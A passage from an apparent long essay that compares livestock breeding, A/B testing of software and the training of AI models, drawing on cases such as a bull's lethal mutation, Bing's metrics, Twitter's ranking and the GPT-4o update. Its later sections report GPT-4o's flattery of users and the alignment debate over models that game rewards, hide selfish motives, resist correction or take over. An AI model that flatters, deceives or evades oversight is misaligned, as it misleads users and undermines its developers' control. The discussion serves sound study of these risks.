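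Inbreeding also increased. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* measured the share of DNA that North American Holsteins had inherited in identical form from both parents. The average rose from 12% in 2011, when the first offspring of bulls chosen by genomic selection were born, to 15% in 2016. Such inbreeding carries the same risk of hidden defects as Bakewell's matings between relatives.

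### Why predictions lose accuracy

Marker effects are reliable only while each marker stays with the same version of the gene. When an animal produces eggs or sperm, its paired chromosomes exchange pieces, and an exchange between a marker and a gene can separate them. If this happens in 1% of eggs and sperm, about 90% of the original pairings survive ten generations and 74% survive thirty. Markers on modern chips are much closer together than this example assumes, but the estimated effect of one gene is often spread over markers some distance away. Part of the accuracy also comes from the calves being closely related to the reference population, and this relationship weakens with every generation.

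Predictions can fail immediately in a different breed. In Holsteins, the letter G at a particular marker may usually accompany the version of a gene that raises milk yield. In Jerseys, which have a long separate history, G may accompany the other version, or the gene may not vary at all. A breeder who applied the Holstein effects to Jerseys would favour the wrong calves and could not detect the mistake from the marker readings alone. Breeders usually correct this by recording more animals of the right breed and generation and estimating the effects again. A breeder who knew the causal mutation could test for it directly, and that test would stay accurate despite exchanges between chromosomes.

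### A popular bull's lethal mutation

Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, a Holstein bull born in 1962, had more than 16,000 daughters, over 500,000 granddaughters and more than 2 million recorded great-granddaughters. He carried a mutation that does no visible harm in a single copy but kills a calf before or around birth if it inherits a copy from each parent. Losses therefore became common only about two decades later, when Chief had so many descendants that breeders were mating them with one another.

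Ranking bulls by their daughters' performance did not reveal the mutation. When both parents are carriers, it ends only a quarter of pregnancies on average, and cows lose pregnancies for many other reasons. When a carrier bull mated with the daughter of another carrier, conception rates were only three or four percentage points lower than usual.

In 2011 researchers at the US Department of Agriculture found the mutation's approximate location without examining any dead calves. They searched the marker readings of healthy Holsteins for stretches of chromosome that were fairly common but that no living animal had inherited from both parents. *Identification of a nonsense mutation in APAF1* (Adams et al., 2016) reports that 23 of 58,453 animals were expected to have two copies of one such stretch on chromosome 5, but none did. The pedigrees of animals with one copy led back to Chief.

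Eight living animals had inherited the whole stretch from one parent and part of it from the other. The lethal mutation could not lie in a part that a living animal had inherited twice, which narrowed the search to about 3.2 million letters of DNA. Adams and colleagues compared the DNA sequences of Chief and three of his sons, two of them carriers, and found three candidates in the protein-coding parts of genes. Two did not alter the protein. The third put a stop signal in a gene called APAF1, so that cells would stop building its protein less than halfway through. Harris Lewin, one of the researchers, told UC Davis that this step took less than 24 hours because they had already sequenced Chief and a carrier son.

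The protein helps cause programmed cell death, which an embryo needs to develop normally. Most mice that lack it die before birth. Among 246,773 Holsteins tested, 5,299 had one copy of the mutation and none had two, though random mating would have produced about 28 with two copies. Adams and colleagues still call the mutation only "likely causal", because another change nearby could have been missed.

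Adams and colleagues estimate that Chief's mutation caused 525,000 abortions worldwide over 35 years and cost about $420 million, at $800 for each lost pregnancy. The estimate assumes 30 million cows and a constant carrier rate of 4.5%. American carrier rates were above 8% in the 1980s and 1990s, so the true losses may have been higher. But they also credit Chief's genes with about $30 billion in extra milk, some seventy times the estimated loss. On these figures, breeders were right to choose him for milk, and excluding his whole line to remove one mutation would have lost far more money than it saved.

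A carrier test lets breeders keep the rest of Chief's genes. Official reports of carrier status began in August 2011, according to *Bovine Exome Sequence Analysis and Targeted SNP Genotyping of Recessive Fertility Defects*. A farmer can still use a carrier bull on cows that are free of the mutation, because none of the calves will have two copies. Norman, Null and VanRaden (2022), in *Evidence of selection against recessive defects*, found that breeders kept using semen from carrier bulls but often passed over their carrier sons. The first tests looked for markers around the mutation, and became less reliable as exchanges between chromosomes separated the markers from the mutation. The test for the mutation itself does not have this problem.

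By 2015 only 2% of American Holsteins were carriers. Adams and colleagues partly credit the discovery of the mutation, but the rate had already fallen to about 3% by 2010, before anyone knew of it. Selection for fertility and changes in which bulls were popular may explain much of that earlier fall. The test's clearest benefit is that it lets breeders avoid mating the remaining carriers with each other.

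Selection for performance does not always remove such a mutation. Adams and colleagues mention a deletion of DNA in some Nordic Red cattle that raises milk yield, but embryos that inherit it from both parents die. Selection for milk kept the deletion common, much as selection for leanness had favoured pigs with one copy of the halothane mutation.

### Editing cattle and pigs

Gene editing changes an animal's DNA directly, so a breeder can add a trait without crossing in another breed. Most Holsteins grow horns, which farmers remove from calves to prevent injuries. Angus cattle are hornless because of a short duplicated piece of DNA, and a calf that inherits one copy of this variant won't grow horns. Crossing the variant into Holsteins also brings in Angus genes that lower milk yield, and breeding those out takes several generations.

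The American company Recombinetics instead put the variant into Holstein cells and cloned two hornless bulls from them, born in 2015. It delivered the variant on a plasmid, a ring of bacterial DNA, as a template for the cells to copy. In 2019 scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) re-examined the cattle's DNA sequences and found that the plasmid itself had also entered the genome, along with genes for antibiotic resistance. The company had looked for unintended changes but had not expected this one or searched for bacterial DNA.

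One of the bulls had already fathered six calves at the University of California, Davis. All six were hornless and healthy, but four had inherited the plasmid. Someone who judged the editing only by whether the calves grew horns would have counted all six as successes. The two calves without the plasmid showed that ordinary breeding could remove it once researchers knew to test for it. The editors knew exactly which DNA change they wanted, although scientists still did not fully understand how it prevents horns. They did not have an adequate check for other changes the procedure had made.

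Editing pigs to resist a virus required more knowledge of the mechanism. Porcine reproductive and respiratory syndrome (PRRS) causes sows to lose litters and makes young pigs ill. Pigs differ in how sick it makes them, but breeders had no fully resistant animals to select. Researchers therefore looked for the proteins that the virus uses to enter pig cells. One candidate was CD169, but pigs without it still became infected. Researchers at the University of Missouri then disabled the gene for another protein, CD163, and reported in 2016 that the edited pigs stayed healthy in a pen with infected ones. A team at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh later removed only the part of CD163 that the virus attaches to, to preserve the protein's other functions.

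The breeding company Genus developed commercial pigs with this smaller change, and the FDA approved them for food production in April 2025. Genus said then that it would seek approval in Mexico, Canada, Japan and other countries that import American pork before selling the pigs to American farmers. The pigs have shown strong resistance in experiments, but the virus mutates quickly, and large herds will be a harder test of whether it can evolve another way into the cells.

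### Breeding cattle for less methane

Cattle release methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, because microbes in their stomachs produce it as they break down feed. An animal that eats more usually grows faster and releases more methane, so selecting against methane can slow growth. Nguyen, Martínez-Álvaro and colleagues (2026), in *Optimisation of selection for methane mitigation by integrating production traits*, estimated how much it would slow and designed a selection criterion to protect growth.

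The data came from 359 steers (castrated males) on one Scottish research farm, 287 of which had their methane measured in sealed chambers. The heritability of daily methane was 0.56, and its genetic correlation was 0.88 with feed intake and 0.58 with growth. The model predicted that selecting the best 10% of animals for low methane would cut methane by 20.6% in one generation, but would also slow growth by 9.7% and make carcasses 4.9% lighter.

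Nguyen and colleagues then calculated residual methane, the part of an animal's breeding value for methane that its breeding values for growth and carcass weight do not predict. Considering only growth, their estimates imply that an animal with an inherited advantage of 0.1 kg in daily growth should produce about 12 g more methane a day. If its breeding value for methane is only 5 g above average, its residual is about −7 g, and the breeder would favour it. Residual methane serves the same purpose as the earlier selection index that kept the calving interval constant. Selecting on it lowered the predicted reduction in methane to 13.7%, with little expected change in growth or carcass weight.

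Measuring methane in chambers is expensive, so the researchers also tried to predict it from microbial genes in the rumen. They chose 43 genes, partly for their correlations with methane and partly for their relevant known functions, such as handling hydrogen. Selecting on these genes alone gave a predicted methane reduction of 17.8%, about as much as the 16.8% from chamber measurements alone, but it also slowed growth.

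Selection using a different set of 41 genes, chosen because they were associated with both less methane and faster growth, reduced methane by 14.0% with no clear change in growth. But when the researchers combined these genes with records of feed intake, growth and carcass weight to predict methane more accurately, selection for low methane again slowed growth, this time by 8.0%. The extra records had made it easier to pick out animals that produced little methane because they ate little.

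These responses are model predictions, and nobody has yet bred a generation of cattle to check them. The sample was small, and the plausible range for the genetic correlation between methane and growth ran from 0.04 to 1. Nguyen and colleagues expect smaller reductions on ordinary farms, where breeders select for many traits at once. Selecting on residual methane also protects only the traits included in its calculation. A study of steers cannot show what would happen to cows' fertility, so breeders would have to measure that separately.

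### Which problems required the mechanism

Knowledge of genes contributed least where breeders already had the right variation in their herds or flocks and could measure the trait they cared about, as with dairy fertility and the survival of Muir's hens. The methane study also relies mainly on measurement, although knowledge of rumen chemistry helped the researchers choose which microbial genes to use.

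Breeders could not easily identify hidden carriers, such as Chief's healthy daughters and pigs with one copy of the halothane mutation, from performance records. Researchers still located Chief's mutation by counting, and breeders could avoid most of the dangerous matings before anyone knew which gene was responsible. Finding the gene made the test more dependable, but breeders did not need to know how the gene's protein works.

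The virus-resistant pigs are the clearest case in which breeders needed to understand the mechanism. They could not have selected for this form of resistance, however many records they kept, because none of their pigs had it. Researchers had to work out how the virus enters a cell, and their first candidate was wrong. They learned this by exposing edited pigs to the virus, so even here they had to measure the result.

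## Steering software by experiments on users, 2000s to 2025

Internet companies choose between versions of their products with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions. The method comes from agricultural research. In the 1920s Ronald Fisher, the statistician who had reconciled Mendel's genes with smoothly varying traits, ran field experiments at the Rothamsted research station in England. He assigned treatments to plots at random so that differences in soil would not favour any treatment. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) traces the A/B test back to this work.

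### How companies select a version

Kohavi and colleagues, who ran experiments at Microsoft, describe a test of a search box on the company's property website. Microsoft earned a fee whenever a visitor used the box to reach a partner's site. Microsoft showed each of six designs, including the existing one, to a different random group of visitors and compared average revenue per user. The best design raised revenue by almost 10%.

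The same steps work for changes that users can't see, such as a new way of ranking search results. A team proposes a change, and the company tests the new version against the old one on a metric, such as how often users click or come back. If the new version does better by more than chance would explain, the company releases it to everyone, and the next proposal has to beat it. In 2013, the team at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, described starting with a small test and then extending the new version to about 10% of users. A later textbook, *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, draws on experience at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft, each of which runs more than 20,000 experiments a year.

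Engineers design the changes they test, whereas breeders mostly have to use the variation already present in their animals. But engineers' reasons for expecting a change to help are often wrong. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the intended metric. Google ran about 12,000 experiments in 2009, and only about 10% led to changes in the business. A company can still keep improving its metric, because testing lets it discard most of the bad guesses.

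The large number of users makes the tests very sensitive. Suppose 20% of users click on a box and a company compares two groups of a million users each. If a new version raises the share to 20.2%, the difference is about three and a half times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The farmer with the invented dairy herd would have needed records from thousands of cows in each of two generations to notice that calving intervals were growing. A search company can detect a much smaller side effect within weeks, provided it measures that effect.

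Some changes still win by luck, just as some plants bear large fruit only because they grew in the richest corner of a field. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about 5% of comparisons between two identical versions show a difference, and in half of those the supposedly new version looks better. A company that tested 1,000 worthless changes would release about 25 of them. Recording errors can also make a change look better than it is. In one Bing experiment, engineers added code that slightly slowed the page after each click, and users appeared to click more, probably because browsers had more time to report each click and fewer went unrecorded.

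### Bing's faulty search results

Bing's executives had two long-term goals, to increase its share of internet searches and its revenue per search. During one experiment, a bug gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Kohavi and colleagues explain that users had to search again to find what they wanted, and clicked on more ads because the ads were more relevant than the results beside them. On these figures, revenue per query also rose by roughly 18%, so a manager who judged the faulty version by the executives' two goals would have released it.

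To find out what had gone wrong with the metric, Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly number of queries into three factors:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session.

A session starts with a query and ends when the user has been inactive for 30 minutes. In an A/B test, the company decides how many users see each version, so the number of users can't show whether people are abandoning the search engine. Sessions per user and queries per session can move in opposite directions. Suppose a user normally has ten sessions a month with two queries in each, or 20 queries. If poor results raise queries per session to 2.3 but sessions fall to 9.6, total queries rise by 10%, to about 22, even though the user is coming back less often.

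The 10% gain in queries would have disappeared once 9% of users had left, and the 30% gain in revenue once 23% had left, if the remaining users kept behaving as they did in the test. The experiment could not measure either loss of users.

Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommended sessions per user as the key metric to increase, because satisfied users come back more often, and Bing made it a central part of its selection criterion. They considered queries per session a poor guide by itself because it falls both when people find an answer quickly and when they give up. Choosing the better metric took some understanding of why people search again, though not of how any particular user decides. Leng's forecasts for the Illinois maize had improved in a similar way when he considered the size of the germ and its oil content separately.

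### Guardrail metrics

Kohavi and colleagues also recommended that Bing try to increase revenue only where this did not reduce sessions per user. Companies call a measurement used this way a guardrail metric. They are not supposed to release a version that makes it worse, however well that version does otherwise, but they do not use it to choose the winner.

Companies can also combine several objectives into one weighted score, as breeders do with a selection index. A guardrail is closer to the minimum standards that Hazel and Lush found less efficient than a total score. Suppose a new version raises revenue by 5% and reduces sessions per user by 0.2%. A strict guardrail on sessions would block it. If the weighted score counts 1% of sessions as much as 10% of revenue, the lost sessions are equivalent to 2% of revenue and the version passes. If 1% of sessions counts as much as 30% of revenue,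 the loss is equivalent to 6% and the version fails. Someone has to choose these weights, so a guardrail is easier to use when nobody can say how much revenue would make up for the loss.

Small losses can get past a guardrail. If a test can't reliably detect a 0.1% fall in sessions, a company might release a hundred changes that each cause such a fall, lowering sessions by 9.5% in total. To catch this, platforms such as Facebook keep a holdout group of users who receive none of the tested changes, as Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. These users serve the same purpose as the unselected chickens that researchers compared with commercial strains.

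A holdout group also allows a much longer experiment. In a nine-year experiment, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) compared Facebook users who saw ads in their newsfeeds with a holdout group who saw none. Across 53,083 users, they found no significant difference in how much the two groups valued Facebook. Any effect of the ads on that value was absent or too small to detect, though many people would have expected one.

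### What Twitter's ranking favoured

In 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked the tweets in each user's main feed by how likely it predicted the user was to engage with them in any of ten ways, such as replying, sharing or lingering. The company's A/B tests had shown that people spent more time on Twitter with this ranking than with the newest tweets first. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) investigated which tweets the ranking favoured and whether users wanted them.

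The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, hiding them from view as it did so. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, mixed together in random order. The researchers did not assign people to different feeds, so the study compares what the two methods would have shown the same person at the same moment.

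Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. The ranked feed also contained more hostility towards the political side the reader opposed. In a preprint of the same study (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), 11.6% of tweets in the ranked feed showed this hostility, compared with 8.5% in the chronological one. Participants also said that the ranked tweets made them feel angrier and worse about the other side. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, likewise found that the ranking favoured emotional and toxic tweets.

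For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see more like it. They rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. On a scale from -1 for "no" to 1 for "yes", political tweets averaged 0.47 in the ranked feed and 0.52 in the chronological one. Participants mostly wanted the political tweets in both feeds, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the ranking showed them politics they disliked.

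Milli and colleagues then tried a different selection criterion, picking the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly 20 that person had rated. These tweets were less angry and less hostile than those in Twitter's ranking, but mainly because fewer came from the other political side and they showed less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility greatly reduced it without showing people more from their own side. As with an index in breeding, the researchers could correct the side effect once they had measured it. However, they had only those 20 or so tweets per person to choose from, and they did not test how people would react to such a feed over time.

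The study does not show why the ranking favoured hostile tweets. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues offer a possible explanation in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (2026), a study of 715 American users in 2024. They compared the values people said they held, such as tradition or caring, with the values expressed in posts. The correlation was 0.30 for posts by accounts people followed but -0.15 for what the ranking promoted. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans.

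Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the reason the ranking favoured such posts. People sometimes reply to a post because they disagree with it, and the ranking may count the reply as a sign of interest. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagements the researchers recorded, but the ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If they are right, giving replies less weight should help. They have not yet tested this by experiment.

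### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025 also won its A/B test. OpenAI published an account of what happened a few days after the release and a longer one on 2 May. The update added the reward based on thumbs ratings and was meant to make better use of fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of its users. OpenAI reported that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. Breeders have the same difficulty with combinations of genes whose effects don't add up.

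The offline tests, which use prepared questions instead of live users, had generally looked good, even those of the model's behaviour. But none of the tests used to approve a release specifically tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for direct harm that a malicious user might do with the model.

OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns. Training had just rewarded the model for earning good thumbs ratings, so getting more of them in the test was weak evidence that it had become more helpful. A test of something else, such as whether users still thought the advice was good a month later, would have been a more independent check.

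Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and some of the expert testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI later called its decision to launch despite testers' doubts "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, a user wrote that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at 500 million.

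By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, to reduce the flattery, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the model's previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, much as dairy breeders had added fertility to their index. It also said it would revise how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, much as Bing had turned from queries to return visits. It planned to let some users try new models before release and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B results were good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. OpenAI announced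 these plans within days of the withdrawal, so they don't show how well the new process works.

The commitment to act on testers' impressions departs most from selection by metric. The testers had noticed something the measurements missed, although they could not say exactly what. Darwin's sheep breeders relied on the same kind of trained judgment. But a company can't trust every such impression, because the Microsoft experiments showed that experts' expectations about users are often wrong.

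### How far the likeness to breeding goes

A company running an A/B test compares whole versions of a product, as a breeder compares whole animals, but it has some advantages over the breeder. It can copy the winning version exactly, whereas a calf inherits only half of a prize cow's genes. Assigning users at random also lets it separate the effect of a version from the circumstances of its users, while breeders could only roughly separate genes from circumstances by comparing relatives.

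Experiments on users work less well when users affect one another. The standard analysis assumes that they don't, but a ranking that rewards angry posts may encourage people to write more of them, and users in both experimental groups will then read them. Muir solved a similar problem with his hens by selecting whole cages. A platform could also compare whole communities of users, but these would be less isolated than cages because people have friends in several communities.

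Users also change their behaviour over time. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang studied this for ads on Google's search pages in *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), and found that an experiment's short-term result does not always predict the result once users have adapted. Greg Linden explains why in *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about their work. Showing more ads raises revenue at first, but the additional ads are worse on average, and people gradually learn to ignore ads. To measure this learning, experimenters can show one group more ads than another for some weeks, then show both groups the same ads. If the first group now clicks less than the second, its users have changed. Linden reports that Google halved its advertising on mobile devices because of this research.

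A dairy breeder avoids this difficulty when weighing milk, because scales don't respond differently after years of use. But the breeder waits years for each generation, while a company can run a new test the next week.

Software companies can also withdraw a bad version much faster than breeders can, partly because they can keep exact copies of earlier versions. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o within five days of starting the release, whereas American seed companies needed about two years to replace the vulnerable maize, and dairy breeders took decades to reverse the decline in fertility. But a company still has to notice the problem. Many users noticed the new version's flattery within days, but a slow loss of trust or a slight rise in hostility across a platform could go unnoticed for years.

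Withdrawing a version of the software may not undo its effects on users. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 25% of those switched to the ranked feed came to regard the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. The switched users also became more conservative on several other political questions, though their hostility towards the other party did not measurably change. Switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable opposite effect.

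That second comparison involved three times as many people, so a small sample does not explain the lack of an effect. The two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment and may have differed in other ways. But Gauthier and colleagues also found that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after the ranking was switched off. X could restore the old feed at once, but that feed would fill with posts from accounts that users had found through the ranking.

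## The breeding comparison in the debate over training AI, 2018 to 2026

People in the AI debate compared training to breeding in reply to another comparison, between training and natural selection. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left the most descendants, yet people today use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in "You Don't Get What You Train For", the fourth chapter of their 2025 book, that training may likewise fail to give an AI the goal it rewards. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), had already objected in 2018 that developers are more like breeders than like natural selection.

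### The argument from evolution

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begins with squirrels. A squirrel that hides nuts is more likely to survive the winter and mate in spring, so natural selection gave squirrels an urge to hide nuts. It did not make them understand winter and hide nuts in order to have offspring, because that would take a sophisticated brain, and their ancestors had to survive many winters without one. Similarly, beavers plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that experimenters have made silent. A taste for sugar led our ancestors to nutritious food but now leads people to eat badly.

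Yudkowsky and Soares write that the role of humans in AI development is "that of natural selection". They expect gradient descent to strengthen whatever inner process most easily improves the score, and they think this is why some models flatter their users. In their view, the training data did not distinguish between helping people and getting people to say that the model had helped, and the models learned to get people to say it.

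This comparison is only part of their case. Alone, it supports only the conclusion that selecting for one thing can produce a creature that pursues another. Their stronger conclusion, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, also requires that developers fail to notice or correct some of these mismatches. Some might appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs. The breeding record is relevant to this requirement because breeders, unlike natural selection, could notice a side effect and change what they selected for.

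Evolution's failure may also be weak evidence about training. Natural selection changes genomes, and a genome specifies only the beginnings of a brain, which then learns for decades. The LessWrong essay *the evolution argument sucks*, from July 2026, argues that no genome could guarantee that a person, however they were raised, would grow up to want as many descendants as possible. Training adjusts a model's weights, which are more like the brain itself. A developer would face evolution's task only if they had to give a model its goals by choosing nothing but its size and learning procedure.

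In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) roughly estimates that a brain that adjusts itself twice a second would make about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the genome once. Most of what the brain has learned is lost when the person dies.

This objection also weakens the comparison with breeding, because breeders select genomes too. Belyaev's team limited the foxes' contact with people because foxes can also learn to be tame. If the objection holds, the foxes' tameness is poor evidence that training will succeed, just as evolution's failure is poor evidence that training will fail.

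One reply to the July essay restates the argument without mentioning evolution. Training adjusts a very complicated system until it scores well, but a good score doesn't show how the system achieves it, so nobody can be confident about how it will behave under new conditions without studying it further. Rauw and colleagues made much the same complaint about breeding farm animals when they called selection a black box technique.

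### Christiano's reply

Christiano made his case in a 2018 comment and returned to it in a June 2022 post. He pointed out that evolution was not aimed at producing animals that would keep pursuing reproduction when conditions changed. Developers can try to make a model's goal persist in this way by training it in situations where the intended goal and other likely goals call for different actions, or where nobody appears to be watching. Similarly, a breeder who wants dogs that are gentle with children, and not merely obedient to their owner, can test them with the owner out of the room.

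Christiano also thought developers could choose an easier target: a corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or switch it off. He compared training for this to breeding an animal for docility, which he considered much easier than breeding it to care about some particular complicated thing. In 2018 he saw a reasonable chance that people could already breed a race of docile superhumans using fairly basic methods.

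His 2022 version was more careful. He wrote that humans bred for friendliness and corrigibility would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the present range of human behaviour. He thought a breeding programme run carefully at every stage by the smartest of the friendly humans would plausibly break down only at a level very far beyond current human abilities. He said breeding suggests a "much more tentative" conclusion than the one people draw from evolution.

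Nobody has run such a programme, and the Siberian foxes are probably the closest thing. Their rapid taming supports the claim that docility is easy to select for. It supports the claim about ability much less, because the researchers did not breed the foxes to be clever and no fox ever had the chance to act against people on any scale.

The Illinois maize experiment also gives reason for caution. Long-term forecasts mostly failed there, while predictions one generation ahead did better. This favours Christiano's careful programme, in which the selectors examine every generation before breeding the next, over any plan to select for a while and then trust the result. But the selectors must still be able to recognise friendliness in people more capable than themselves.

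### Traits outside the test

After Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, a commenter on LessWrong asked how they would answer Christiano. A staff member at their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied. He was not a technical researcher and stressed that he was giving his own view.

His main example was the tiger. Humans easily notice its bright orange coat, but deer and other prey have trouble telling orange from green, so natural selection did little to remove it. He argued that a selection process acts only on what its test can detect, and everything else can change freely. Developers do not know which features of a model their tests miss, or when one of those features will start to matter. Farmers had this problem with weeds that passed inspection because they looked like the crop.

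He also thought breeders had an advantage that AI developers lack. A dog breeder starts with a familiar animal that varies in fairly predictable ways, and can change it only so much. Even so, he pointed out, the breeders who produced pugs and bulldogs also gave them breathing problems.

The pug is a weaker example of a hidden side effect than the tiger's coat. Anyone can hear a pug's breathing trouble, and it follows largely from the flat face that breeders wanted. They could have bred for longer muzzles at any time. Dairy fertility fits his argument better, because breeders were slow to notice its decline.

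The commenter also objected to a drawing in the reply, in which many differently shaped blobs all satisfy the same test. The drawing implies that training could produce any of them. But neural networks are biased towards simple rules, so some of the shapes are much more likely than others.

Suppose a developer trains a model on questions, none of them about Belgium, where the best answer is always the one the user likes most. Many rules fit the data perfectly, including these three: give the best answer, give the answer the user likes most, or give the best answer except to questions about Belgium. Counting possible rules gives the third the same weight as the others, and there are endless variants of it, with exceptions for other countries or topics. The bias towards simplicity makes the model unlikely to learn any of these variants, but it does not ensure that the model learns to give the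 best answer, because pleasing the user may be just as simple.

The evidence for a bias towards simple rules is fairly good. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) explains that many more settings of a network's weights produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an experiment in which networks relied on a simpler feature even though it separated the examples by a narrower margin.

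However, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out that a bias towards simplicity helps a network with new cases only if the pattern in the data is simple. Human values may not be simple, and *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that training a powerful model on data meant to convey them could produce a simplistic and dangerous substitute. The paper cites a theory that training can favour a simple but less accurate solution over an accurate but complicated one.

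The commenter also thought developers had an advantage over breeders because they can specify billions of examples of the behaviour they want. Developers have trained models to write perfect English, while nobody could breed a dog to speak it. The MIRI staff member accepted that the bias was real and gave some cause for hope, but he insisted that anyone who builds such systems must show that they have chosen the right data. He thought nobody had come close to showing this.

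The commenter criticised the explanation but agreed that the danger was real. He expected trouble when AIs train other AIs on data they generated themselves, too fast for people to check. A mistake in the reward would then teach the model exactly the wrong thing. This differs from the tiger's coat because the training would work as designed, but the selection criterion would be wrong.

The remaining, narrower disagreement is about how far a developer can predict a model's behaviour from its training data. The success of present training methods is evidence against the view that the outcome is close to random. But most of that success has been in conditions fairly similar to training, and the MIRI staff member was mainly worried about behaviour in less similar ones.

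### Dogs, and what a genome cannot hold

The January 2026 LessWrong essay on selective breeding and gradient descent, cited earlier on precision, presents dogs as a reassuring case. It says that, compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, lower resting levels of stress hormones, and a strong hormonal response to human faces. It also says, without giving figures, that many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted and that most such attacks come from breeds that people selected for aggression.

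The essay then argues that training should work better than breeding, both because gradient descent is more precise and because a language model, unlike a dog's genome, can represent concepts such as that of a good companion. A model can give a good definition of genetic fitness, for instance, or a sensible list of what people want from a dog. Developers may be able to connect these concepts to the model's behaviour. The essay's example is a model that recognises when a distressed user believes something irrational and gently says so.

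The essay acknowledges that a model can understand what its developers want without acting on it. Finer adjustments also pass on developers' mistakes more efficiently. If users give slightly more thumbs-up ratings to flattering answers, gradient descent can reinforce flattery even if the preference is too slight for a breeder to act on. Greater precision therefore helps only to the extent that the reward measures the right thing.

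It is also unclear whether a dog's loyalty would be safe in something much more powerful. The essay describes superintelligent dogs that replace humans with better owners, who love and play with them more than people ever could. Dogs that wanted company would behave the same as dogs that wanted what is good for humans, as long as humans were the best company available.

Others still prefer the comparison with evolution because they expect an AI's conditions to change drastically. One commenter argued that human desires stopped reliably leading to reproduction when technology gave people many more ways to satisfy them, and that an AI would go through the same kind of change if it went from answering questions to being able to take over. He thought developers could not test for this in advance, because an AI would not believe a pretend chance to take power, just as a person would not believe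 a pretend chance to become emperor of the galaxy. He compared giving an AI real power in small amounts to handing a rebellious general one battalion at a time.

Breeders did face new conditions, such as the maize fungus of 1970, but the maize had no more options than before, and seed companies could replace it. The breeding record contains no case in which a bred population became able to resist its breeders, so it cannot settle this objection. But evolution is weak evidence too, because nothing was trying to keep early humans interested in reproduction as their circumstances changed.

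In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich use domestication to answer the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who expects natural selection among competing AI systems to make them selfish and power-seeking. They reply that a domestic species is one whose reproduction people control, and that its traits depend on what those people want. By this test, AI systems are still domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release.

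They add that being domesticated does not make an AI system safe, since people have bred some dogs to be vicious and an army might do the same with AI. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power, would be a grave danger. They also discuss whether market pressure on developers could produce selfish systems that no single company intended.

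They consider the objection that an intelligent AI might work out what its selectors want and hide its selfishness. They answer that this assumes the AI is already selfish, which is what the argument was supposed to explain. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, whose argument requires selfishness to build up over generations. It is less reassuring about training in general, because a motive that arises for some other reason can survive if it leads to behaviour that scores well.

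### One behaviour, three motives

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research examined that possibility in 2025 with their behavioral selection model. In this model, an AI contains cognitive patterns, which are recurring pieces of inner computation that influence what the AI does. Training strengthens the patterns whose actions earn reward. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore predict which patterns will be influential once the AI is in use by considering which ones lead to actions that get them selected.

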